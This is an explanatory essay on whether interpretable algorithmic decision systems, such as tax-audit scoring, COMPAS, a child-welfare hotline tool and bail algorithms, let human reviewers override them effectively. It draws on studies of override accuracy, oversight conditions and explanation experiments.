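# Interpretable and Non-Interpretable Algorithmic Systems, and Whether Interpretability Secures Human Override

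## What do "interpretable" and "override" mean for an automated decision?

An automated decision system is a computer program that takes in facts about a person or a case and produces a result that somebody acts on. Banks use such systems to grade loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and tax authorities to choose whose returns to examine. Legal and political theorists call a system interpretable if it works by factors that an ordinary official could read and follow. They call it non-interpretable if it works by patterns that a computer has extracted from large stores of past records, which even the programmers may be unable to put into words. They care about the difference because an official who cannot follow a system seems badly placed to overrule it.

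Suppose a tax authority has money to audit only a few returns in every hundred and picks them with a points list. A return gets three points if deductions exceed 40% of income, two if most of the income comes from a cash business, two if the taxpayer bought property in a year of falling income, and one if the return arrived late. Staff audit every return with five points or more. A café owner with deductions above 40% of her income and mostly cash takings gets 3 + 2 = 5 points, so she is audited. An official can tell her why, and she can check the sum herself and see that she would not have been audited if her deductions had been below 40%.

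Now suppose the authority replaces the list with a large learned model. Its programmers give a machine-learning algorithm the records of several hundred thousand past audits, with two thousand items about each taxpayer and the outcome of each audit. The algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs closely match the known outcomes. The model outputs 0.83 for the café owner's return, and the authority audits everyone above 0.80. A programmer could print every weight, but nobody could use the printout to explain why the café owner was picked, because the 0.83 results from thousands of small interactions, hardly any of which matters on its own.

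Both versions are invented, but the US Internal Revenue Service does use data mining (the automated search for patterns in large datasets) to pick out people for possible audits, as IEET's *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)* describes.

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky distinguished interpretable from non-interpretable systems in two law-review articles, *Governmental Data Mining and its Alternatives* (2011) and *Transparent predictions* (2013). John Danaher reports Zarsky's test in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), an article on government by algorithm. A system is interpretable if people can reduce it to a "human language explanation" and understand the rationales and factors behind its results. A system whose factors are too complex for that is non-interpretable, and Danaher worries that people reviewing its output may be unable to second-guess it.

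Zarsky also separated searches in which people fix the pattern in advance from searches in which the algorithm finds the pattern. This distinction is not quite the same as the one between interpretable and non-interpretable systems. The points list could have come out of a free search through old audits and would still be interpretable, because interpretability depends on the form of the result, regardless of who or what found it.

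Danaher argues that citizens need to know more about a tax algorithm than that it picks out likely evaders. They must be able to examine the factors that trigger it, though they do not need every technical detail. He shows why knowing a system's purpose is not enough with the example of Amazon's "chaotic storage" warehouses, where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space. The workers understand the purpose but cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions, because no person could keep track of all the barcodes and free shelves. He adds in a note that machine learning researchers often use the term to mean "interpretable by appropriately trained peers", which he thinks falls short of what politics requires. A system can therefore be interpretable to a statistician but not to a taxpayer, and the word "interpretable" alone does not specify to whom.

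### Where the human stands

A separate set of terms describes what people do while a system runs. The terms come from the debate over military drones, and Danaher applies them to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. If the model selects the café owner for an audit, no notice goes out until an inspector signs it. With a human on the loop, notices go out automatically, but an inspector monitors the queue and can stop one. With humans out of the loop, notices go out and nobody can intervene.

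The loop metaphor doesn't make clear how being "in the loop" differs from being "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would stop, the person is in the loop and works as a "gate". If it would carry on by default, the person is on the loop and works as a "switch", able to redirect the process but not needed to run it. An older scale of automation levels treated this difference as just one more step, from a level where the computer acts if the human approves to one where it acts unless the human vetoes in time. The difference is large for a busy inspector. If she does nothing, the café's audit goes ahead when she is a switch but not when she is a gate.

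Danaher's example of a human on the loop fits this test badly. His imagined system issues recommendations, arrest warrants and court summonses by itself, but human agents decide whether to carry them out. If a summons has no effect until an agent acts on it, Baum and Laux would put the agent in the loop. The answer also depends on the process in question. The same inspector may be on the loop for choosing whom to audit and in the loop for deciding how much tax the café owner owes.

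### Override, modification and withdrawal

"Overruling the system" can mean three different things, and different people usually hold the power to do each.

An override sets aside or replaces an automated system's output in one case. Suppose a model flags a café owner for a tax audit because of odd deductions. An inspector sees that the café burned down in March, which explains the deductions, and removes the owner from the audit list. The inspector is the reviewer, the person who checks outputs and is allowed to override them. The override does not change the model, so if another café burns down next year, the model will flag that owner too.

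Modification changes the rules, weights or data, and therefore the system's future outputs. For the points list, this might mean raising the threshold from five to six. For the learned model, it might mean retraining on corrected records. Programmers or an outside supplier normally do this work, and a reviewer may have no access to it. Baum and Laux make the same distinction by timing. Someone who watches in real time can change the decision at hand, whereas someone who reviews the logs each week can only adjust parameters or order retraining, and past decisions stand unless somebody reopens them.

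Withdrawal means the authority stops using the system, temporarily or permanently. A minister, an agency head or a court can order it.

All three powers appear in the history of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use in *State v. Loomis* but barred judges from treating the score as decisive, so each judge is free to depart from it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that multiple jurisdictions have gone further and restricted, modified or withdrawn risk assessment tools of this kind. Defendants hold none of the three powers. They cannot inspect the formula or contest its inputs, and they can challenge its use only through an ordinary appeal.

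### Following a system and being able to change it

Interpretability and openness to human modification are separate properties, though people often describe interpretable systems as the ones humans can modify. A system is interpretable to someone who can understand how it works. Whether that person can change it depends on what their job, the law and the machinery allow. There are everyday examples of systems with both properties, only one, or neither.

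| | Someone on the spot can change the system or set its result aside | Nobody on the spot can |
|---|---|---|
| People understand it | Understood and changeable: a teacher's marking spreadsheet. She chose the weights for homework and exams and can alter them tonight. | Understood but fixed: a car-park barrier that charges the posted hourly rate. Driver and attendant both know the rule, and neither can make the barrier charge less. |
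| People do not understand it | Opaque but overridable: an email spam filter. The user has no idea why it caught a friend's message, and drags the message back to the inbox. | Opaque and fixed: a bank's fraud model that declines a card at the till. Neither shopper nor cashier can explain the refusal or reverse it. |

The tax systems can fall into any of the four cells. If a statute sets the points list and gives officials no discretion, an official can explain the café owner's five points to her but must still audit her. If the authority lets inspectors strike names from the learned model's list, they can set aside a result they cannot explain.

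The table also depends on whose position you consider. The company that owns the car park can reprogram the barrier in a minute, and someone at the bank can presumably release the payment. "Fixed" nearly always means fixed for a particular person at a particular time, so the right-hand column reflects how an organisation has divided its powers at least as much as it reflects the technology. The left-hand column also includes different powers, since the teacher modifies her spreadsheet while the email user only overrides a single result.

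### Why people cannot see inside

A system is usually called opaque when people cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

The tax authority could run into any of these problems. It might keep the points list secret so that evaders cannot arrange their affairs around it, even though the list is simple enough for anyone to apply. It might publish the list as computer code, which a programmer could read easily but the café owner could not read at all. Or it might publish the learned model with all its weights, and its own programmers would still be unable to say why the café owner scored 0.83. Only this last case is non-interpretable in Zarsky's sense.

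Writers use "black box" both for models too complicated for anyone to understand and for models that a company will not show, which blurs the distinction. COMPAS is the standard example of secrecy. Rost classes it as a fairly simple statistical model whose reasoning any reviewer with statistical training could assess, given access. Trade-secret law prevents that access. Danaher uses "hiddenness" for a different concern, the covert collection of people's data. This is a privacy problem, and it can arise even with a system whose workings everyone understands.

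The causes call for different remedies. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, better regulation and education can reduce secrecy and illiteracy, while complexity is inherent to machine learning. The claim about complexity is too sweeping, since a machine-learning algorithm can also produce a short list of rules. Systems can also be complex without machine learning. Danaher points out that programmers add new algorithms to old ones written by other teams, until the useful output comes from the interaction of many parts. Even if each part is simple, one person would need an extremely long time to work through the whole system.

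Opacity also varies with the observer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in principle from those that are opaque only in practice. An expert may be able to understand each connection in a model but be unable to examine the whole model because it has too many connections. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. "Shallow" opacity comes from power structures and "standard" opacity from the method of processing, much as in Burrell's scheme. The paper adds "deep" opacity, which concerns the information in the data and how well it holds up when new methods or additional data arrive.

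### Degrees and kinds of interpretability

Computer scientists mostly treat interpretability as a matter of degree. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) gives the common definition, the degree to which a human can comprehend a model or a decision. But there are several things a human could comprehend, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a much-cited attempt to clarify the term, distinguishes three.

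Simulatability is how well a person can predict the output of a model as a whole for a given input. In the strict version, a person takes the input and the model's parameters and works through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this with the four-line points list, but hardly anyone could with four hundred lines, although the arithmetic would be no harder. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* therefore denies that simple-looking types of model are interpretable by nature, since a weighted sum with enough factors can be less transparent than a small neural network. A large model can also take little work to apply to a single case. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, might have 4,096 end points and yet need only twelve questions to place any one return, because 2¹² = 4,096. A person could trace the café owner's path in a minute without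 understanding the tree as a whole.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and step to have a plain meaning, as "three points for high deductions" does. Plain meanings can still mislead. In a weighted sum that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw a positive weight could wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

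Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For simple weighted sums, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for the methods that train large neural networks. This kind of transparency bears on why the weights took the values they did, which an outside auditor may want to know, rather than on the café owner's question of why her return produced 0.83.

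A model is interpretable by construction if its designers restricted its form from the start so that people could follow it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the best-known case for building models this way, lists some of the restrictions. One is sparsity, the use of very few factors, on the ground that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. Another is monotonicity, which might require, for instance, that larger unexplained deposits never lower a taxpayer's score. The article also argues that no single definition of interpretability could cover all fields, and it places models on a spectrum of transparency.

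A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, added afterwards without changing the model. A separate program might highlight the parts of a scan that most affected a diagnosis, point to earlier tumours that the model treated as similar, or explain the diagnosis in an English sentence. Such an account can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model works. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* observes that people, too, may reach a decision by one process and later justify it by another. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these accounts in serious decisions.

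The café owner might not notice the difference between the two systems, because under either she could receive a letter giving high deductions and cash income as the reasons for her audit. If the authority used the points list, the letter sets out the whole calculation and she can redo it herself. If it used the learned model, a second program wrote those reasons after the model had produced its 0.83, and she cannot check them against the model.

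## Can people overrule a system they do not understand?

Danaher doubts that people can overrule a system they do not understand, and his reason comes from a larger argument about political legitimacy, which a public body needs before it can rightfully force its decisions on people. Some philosophers judge legitimacy by results alone, so that a tax authority is legitimate if it catches evaders and leaves honest people in peace. Others judge it by procedure and ask whether the people affected could understand the decision and take part in it. Danaher requires both, because a court judged only by results could treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty made its verdicts more accurate, while one judged only by procedure could keep reaching harmful verdicts as long as it treated everyone with respect.

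He adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by the people who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better than others at finding good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should decide. Estlund resists the conclusion because authorities owe citizens reasons that citizens can understand, and the experts may be unable to supply them. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts and argues as follows:

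1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's chaotic storage. Warehouse staff used to shelve similar items together, so anyone could find a novel among the novels, but now they depend on the algorithm's directions. Danaher counts the workers as on the loop, and presumably they could ignore the directions, but they would have no better idea of where to go. Amazon had good reasons to adopt the system, which wastes less stock and turns it over faster. Danaher fears that public authorities will adopt algorithms for equally good reasons, starting with ones that are easy to understand, until officials defer to systems that nobody can understand.

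The obvious remedy is to have an official review each output and give her the power to override it. Danaher's first objection is that a non-interpretable system, or a tangle of interacting algorithms, may leave her ill-equipped to second-guess anything. A legislature could insist on interpretable systems. He expects that this would sacrifice some of the benefits, that companies and agencies with a stake in the opaque systems would fight it, and that it would be very hard to do once those systems already dominated a field. (He also objects that review would hand power to experts, which is a worry about accountability more than about override.)

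Understanding may matter for two reasons. Citizens may have a right to understand the decisions that bind them, and that right would hold even if officials corrected an opaque system perfectly. Officials may also need to understand a system to correct it. The second claim is about what people can do, so evidence can count against it.

### The arithmetic of override

A reviewer can do harm as well as good, since she may overturn outputs that were right. Take a system that gives yes-or-no answers, so that overturning a wrong answer always produces a right one. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of right outputs that she overturns. If every error matters equally, her effect on the share of correct decisions is

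net gain = e·h − (1 − e)·f

The first term counts the errors she fixes and the second the errors she creates. The table works this out for 1,000 cases.

| System's error rate | Reviewer | Errors fixed | Errors created | Correct decisions, before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | h = 60%, f = 5% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 900, then 915 |
| 2% | h = 60%, f = 5% | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 980, then 943 |
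| 2% | h = 60%, f = 1% | 12 of 20 | about 10 of 980 | 980, then about 982 |

The reviewer in the first two rows has the same skill in both, but she improves the weaker system and makes the better one worse, because the better one leaves her fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overturn. Review reduces errors only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, so a more accurate system needs a more discerning reviewer. At an error rate of 10%, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, and at 2%, more than 49 times as likely. Her actual ratio is twelve, so she helps only when the system errs in more than about 7.7% of cases.

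Understanding the system helps only if it raises h relative to f. Suppose an explanation simply makes the reviewer more suspicious, so that she now overturns 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. With the first system, she fixes 80 errors and creates 90, so a gain of 15 correct decisions becomes a loss of 10. Experiments that vary how much of a model people see can test whether explanations help reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones or only make them more suspicious.

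An agency can do the same calculation from its own records. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) gives the formula for methods that replace a majority vote with another answer: the number of overrides that corrected a wrong answer, minus the number that replaced a right one with a wrong one, divided by the number of cases. In the first row of the table, 57% of the reviewer's 105 overrides corrected a wrong answer, compared with only 20% of her 61 overrides in the second row. The calculation is possible only if someone eventually finds out the right answer. A tax authority that removes a name from the audit list may never learn whether the taxpayer was cheating.

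Some errors also matter more than others. If the inspector can only remove names from the list, each error she fixes spares an honest taxpayer and each error she creates lets off an evader. An authority that considers sparing an honest taxpayer five times as important as catching an evader would accept letting off 49 evaders to spare 12 honest taxpayers, even though the number of correct decisions falls.

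Review also costs money and does not catch every error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to review entries that software reads from financial documents. Let q be the probability that an entry is correct, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of a review and r the probability that the entry is wrong after review. Accepting the entry costs (1 − q)·L on average and reviewing it costs c + r·L, so review is worthwhile only if q < 1 − r − c/L. With a loss of $500, a review cost of $10 and a 3% chance of error after review, the threshold is 95%. Increasing the loss to $50,000 raises the threshold only to just under 97%. However large the loss, review is not worthwhile if it makes the entry more likely to be wrong.

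### Evidence the system lacks

The formula has no term for understanding. The inspector does not need to know how the model arrived at 0.83 to take the café owner off the audit list because the café burned down. She knows something the model was not given, and she would be right to act on it whether the number came from a points list or from millions of weights.

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see whether real officials can overrule a system they do not understand. Workers on Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be taken from home or reported again. It used hundreds of items from county records, including the family's welfare, criminal and behavioural health histories. Workers saw only the score, not the reasons for it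 or the values behind it. If the score for risk of removal reached 18, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

The county later discovered that some database queries had mistakenly returned zeros, so the tool had shown wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

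The workers took the tool into account. Of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. But they also used their own judgment. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the other calls in that range. The home visits supported their judgment, as social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations in the underestimated group and after 15% of the others.

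The workers did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake, so they overturned 43% of the mistaken labels and at most 34% of the correct ones. With f near 34%, they would overturn more mistaken labels than correct ones only if more than two in five labels were mistaken. This comparison is too harsh on the workers, because the score covers only one kind of risk, and they may have good reasons not to investigate a family whose high score was calculated correctly. But the gap between 43% and 34% is much smaller than the gap for underestimated calls, perhaps partly because these overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

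De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers, who had no explanation of the score, had heard the call and could open the original records, which often held the correct values that the tool had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so a worker hired later, who had never screened a call without a score, might do worse. Because the study was retrospective, the researchers could not tell how much each of these factors helped. They are also unsure that an explanation would have helped. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led workers to trust the summary and stop looking at the records.

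People therefore don't always need to understand a system to overrule it. Danaher's worry still applies in a narrower form, because a reviewer who can't see how the system works needs some other source of information about the case. The hotline workers had one. An official who receives only a name and a score has none, like the warehouse worker, whatever the law allows her to do.

### Reliability in place of explanation

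An official in that position may still have good reason to accept the output if the system has passed proper tests. Medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled explanation of its effect. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because a theory of how breast cancer spreads favoured removing as much tissue as possible, and they kept performing it until clinical trials proved the theory false. On this view, a hospital should treat a black box as it treats a drug, testing it on real patients against the existing standard of care and using it only for the tasks on which it has passed.

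Some defenders of this position go further and call the preference for interpretable medical systems a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate models miss more disease. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't. The reply has some force, because an accurate diagnosis doesn't help a patient if the doctor disregards it. But it depends on doctors' attitudes, which good trial results might change.

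Testing and explanation are not interchangeable when people must decide whether to override a system. A trial measures the model's error rate, e. A hospital can use that rate to decide whether to adopt or withdraw the system, and to work out how discerning a reviewer would have to be to improve on it. But a doctor cannot use it to identify which of this morning's scans are among the 2% that the model got wrong. If she has nothing else to go on, the trial gives her a reason to follow the model every time, which makes her review a formality.

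*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. The hotline evidence suggests one reason for this distinction. A doctor can weigh an unexplained diagnosis against what she learned from examining the patient, whereas an autonomous system leaves out her judgment.

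### The case against discretion

All this assumes that override is worth having. Zarsky argued that taking discretion away from officials can be a benefit, because officials carry biases they may not notice. In a passage that Danaher quotes, Zarsky writes that limiting human discretion and intuition "protects minorities and other weaker groups". He also suggests that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority, who could count on leniency from human officials but not from a computer. Danaher does not endorse the argument. Bias can enter when programmers translate a task into steps or the steps into code, although he thinks careful designers could filter some of it out.

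The best evidence for Zarsky's view comes from American bail courts, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

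Evaluating those overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. A judge may also depart from the algorithm because she wants to release more people, not because she is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues addressed both problems by asking how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge did. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

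The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. Across all the judges, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The results assume that judges try only to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city directs. The findings held when the researchers tried other definitions of misconduct and analyzed defendants separately by race, age and charge.

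The judges could understand this algorithm. It added up points for factors such as age at first arrest and the number of earlier convictions. The court had trained all the judges on the scoring, and they could get the full list of factors if they wanted to calculate the score themselves. The system was interpretable by Zarsky's test, and most of the judges who overrode it would have done better not to.

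The more skilled and less skilled judges used the information behind the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm left out. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave far more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' financial resources, while the less skilled gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They were reacting to noise, while the more skilled judges had useful outside evidence, as the hotline workers did.

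Working conditions may explain part of the contrast with Allegheny County. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before speaking to the defendant, in hearings that lasted under five minutes. The hotline workers had information from the call and time to search the records.

Expertise can also make people too ready to intervene. Danaher mentions that when teams of humans and computers played competitive chess, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

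The evidence on race is mixed for Zarsky's claim. The less skilled judges' interest in race supports the claim. So does earlier work by the economist Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool widened the racial gap. After the county adopted the tool, workers investigated slightly fewer reports about black children and slightly more about white children.

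A court that accepted the bail findings might want to let only the best tenth of judges override the algorithm, but it would have trouble identifying them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges were skilled, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to tell which ones.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Evidence about the case is one thing a reviewer needs, and there are others. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what must be true of a person if she is to reduce the risks of the system she oversees. They give four conditions, which they treat as jointly necessary and sufficient:

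- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the courses open to her and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder a reviewer and match each one to the conditions it affects. Two of them are what most people mean by interpretability: how understandable the system is and how clearly it presents its inputs and outputs. Both improve only epistemic access, which training, knowledge of the field and freedom from time pressure also improve. The inspector's knowledge of the café fire is also epistemic access, and it did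 not come from the model.

On causal power, Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that colleagues routinely ignore. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that a reviewer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. They write that giving her responsibility without control creates an illusion of human control. Understanding and control may also affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

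Self-control fails when people are exhausted or when dull work makes their minds wander, as might happen to someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars that never goes wrong. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found the work frustrating and ineffective. Faas and colleagues conclude that reviewers need sustained motivation as well as understanding and control.

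Kentucky's bail score in 2011 was easy to understand, with twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to seven points each. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that about 90% of defendants scored as low or moderate risk in the months before June of that year, yet judges released only 32% of them without demanding money. The legislature then recommended that judges demand no money from defendants in those two groups. The calculation stayed the same, and judges still saw only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She attributes this to judges expecting less blame if a released defendant committed a crime, because they could now say they had followed the official advice.

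*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Interpretability might still affect a reviewer's intentions indirectly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who must file a report on every override may let a bad output stand if she thinks she could not justify the override. With a points list, she can name the item that misfired in her report, but with the learned model she has only a score of 0.83 to set her own account of the case against. That is easy enough when a café has burned down, but harder when she has only a well-founded suspicion.

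## Does seeing how a model works help people catch its mistakes?

An inspector using a points list can identify the item that caused an error, but only after she notices that something is wrong. In an experiment with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that seeing how a model works could make people correct its mistakes less. Designers of interpretable models had often assumed that it would help people notice more mistakes. The paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, revised 2021), is still the best-known experiment on the question.

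### Pricing apartments

The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side from eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, square footage, maintenance fee, days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most also got a prediction from a linear regression, a weighted sum like the tax authority's points list but with a result in dollars.

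The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and it was either clear, with every weight on the screen, or a black box. The versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences in the model's accuracy could not explain why some groups did better than others.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom got no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices, then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

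The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. Apartment 12, which the researchers made up, had 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1,050,000 in total, which was $700,000 more than it would add for the same apartment with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay that much for two spare bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, and anyone with a clear model could see the $350,000 figure.

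The clear two-factor model was the most simulatable, meaning that people who saw it were the best at guessing its predictions. But people who saw a clear model, with either two or eight factors, gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price for apartment 12 than people who saw a black box. Their estimates for apartment 11, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, were also further from the actual sale price. On average, people who saw any model priced both apartments higher than people who saw none.

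Transparency didn't help with the ten ordinary apartments either. The model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to copy it, but they strayed from the clear two-factor model about as much as from the eight-factor black box.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere, and got much the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 people instead estimated all twelve prices before they heard there would be a model, and could revise their estimates once they saw its predictions. This time, people with a clear model corrected the two bad predictions about as well as people with a black box.

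This experiment also measured how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. If someone first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, she has moved half the way, so her "weight of advice" is 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the clear two-factor model and the black box with eight factors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes for the earlier failures. The weights on the screen might have distracted people from the apartment. The guessing step might also have done harm, because people who could predict the model well had just written down a price far too high. People with a black box seemed to assume the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

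The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. Half the participants were told in a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, people with a clear model again corrected the model less than people with a black box. Participants who saw the message corrected more, and the researchers found no significant difference between the clear model and the black box in that group. Because the gap appeared even without the guessing step, distraction looks like the better explanation.

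The message pointed to an odd fact about the case, the kind of information that helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County. It contained no information about the model.

Visible weights did help the researchers. Before any participant had seen an apartment, they read the weights and worked out what sort of apartment would make the model fail. A tax authority's analysts could test a points list in the same way, but an inspector working through a queue of returns has a different job and much less time.

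### The average effect of explanations

The apartment experiments used one simple model, and researchers have since tested many other models and kinds of explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. One analysis, with 7,706 participants, compared people who got an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who got only the prediction. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which means that if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of the people without one.

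Most of the benefit came from the prediction. People who got both a prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, which would put the average member of the first group ahead of about 70% of the second. Haag estimates that explanations had an effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it listed the important factors, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the result.

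Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average, and explanations made no difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that most participants had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the studies included conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case.

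In studies that gave people explanations without this feedback, the person and the model together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. In studies that gave both, they did 0.3 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten may account for the difference. If Berger and colleagues are right, tax inspectors are less likely to benefit from explanations, because they seldom get such feedback.

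### Right advice and wrong advice

People can make more accurate decisions on average even while catching fewer of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 68 of its right answers and correct 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so they get 78 cases right. With explanations, they accept 76 right answers but correct only 6 wrong ones, so they get 82 right. In a group of experiments, explanations improved people's decisions, but never beyond the accuracy of the AI itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, raises the possibility that participants simply trusted the AI more, without getting better at catching its mistakes.

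People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong outputs, but they can also err by rejecting its correct ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues as evidence that remedies for one error tend to worsen the other. Ordinary explanations could increase over-reliance. Contrastive explanations, which give reasons for different answers side by side, reduced it but made people reject more good advice.

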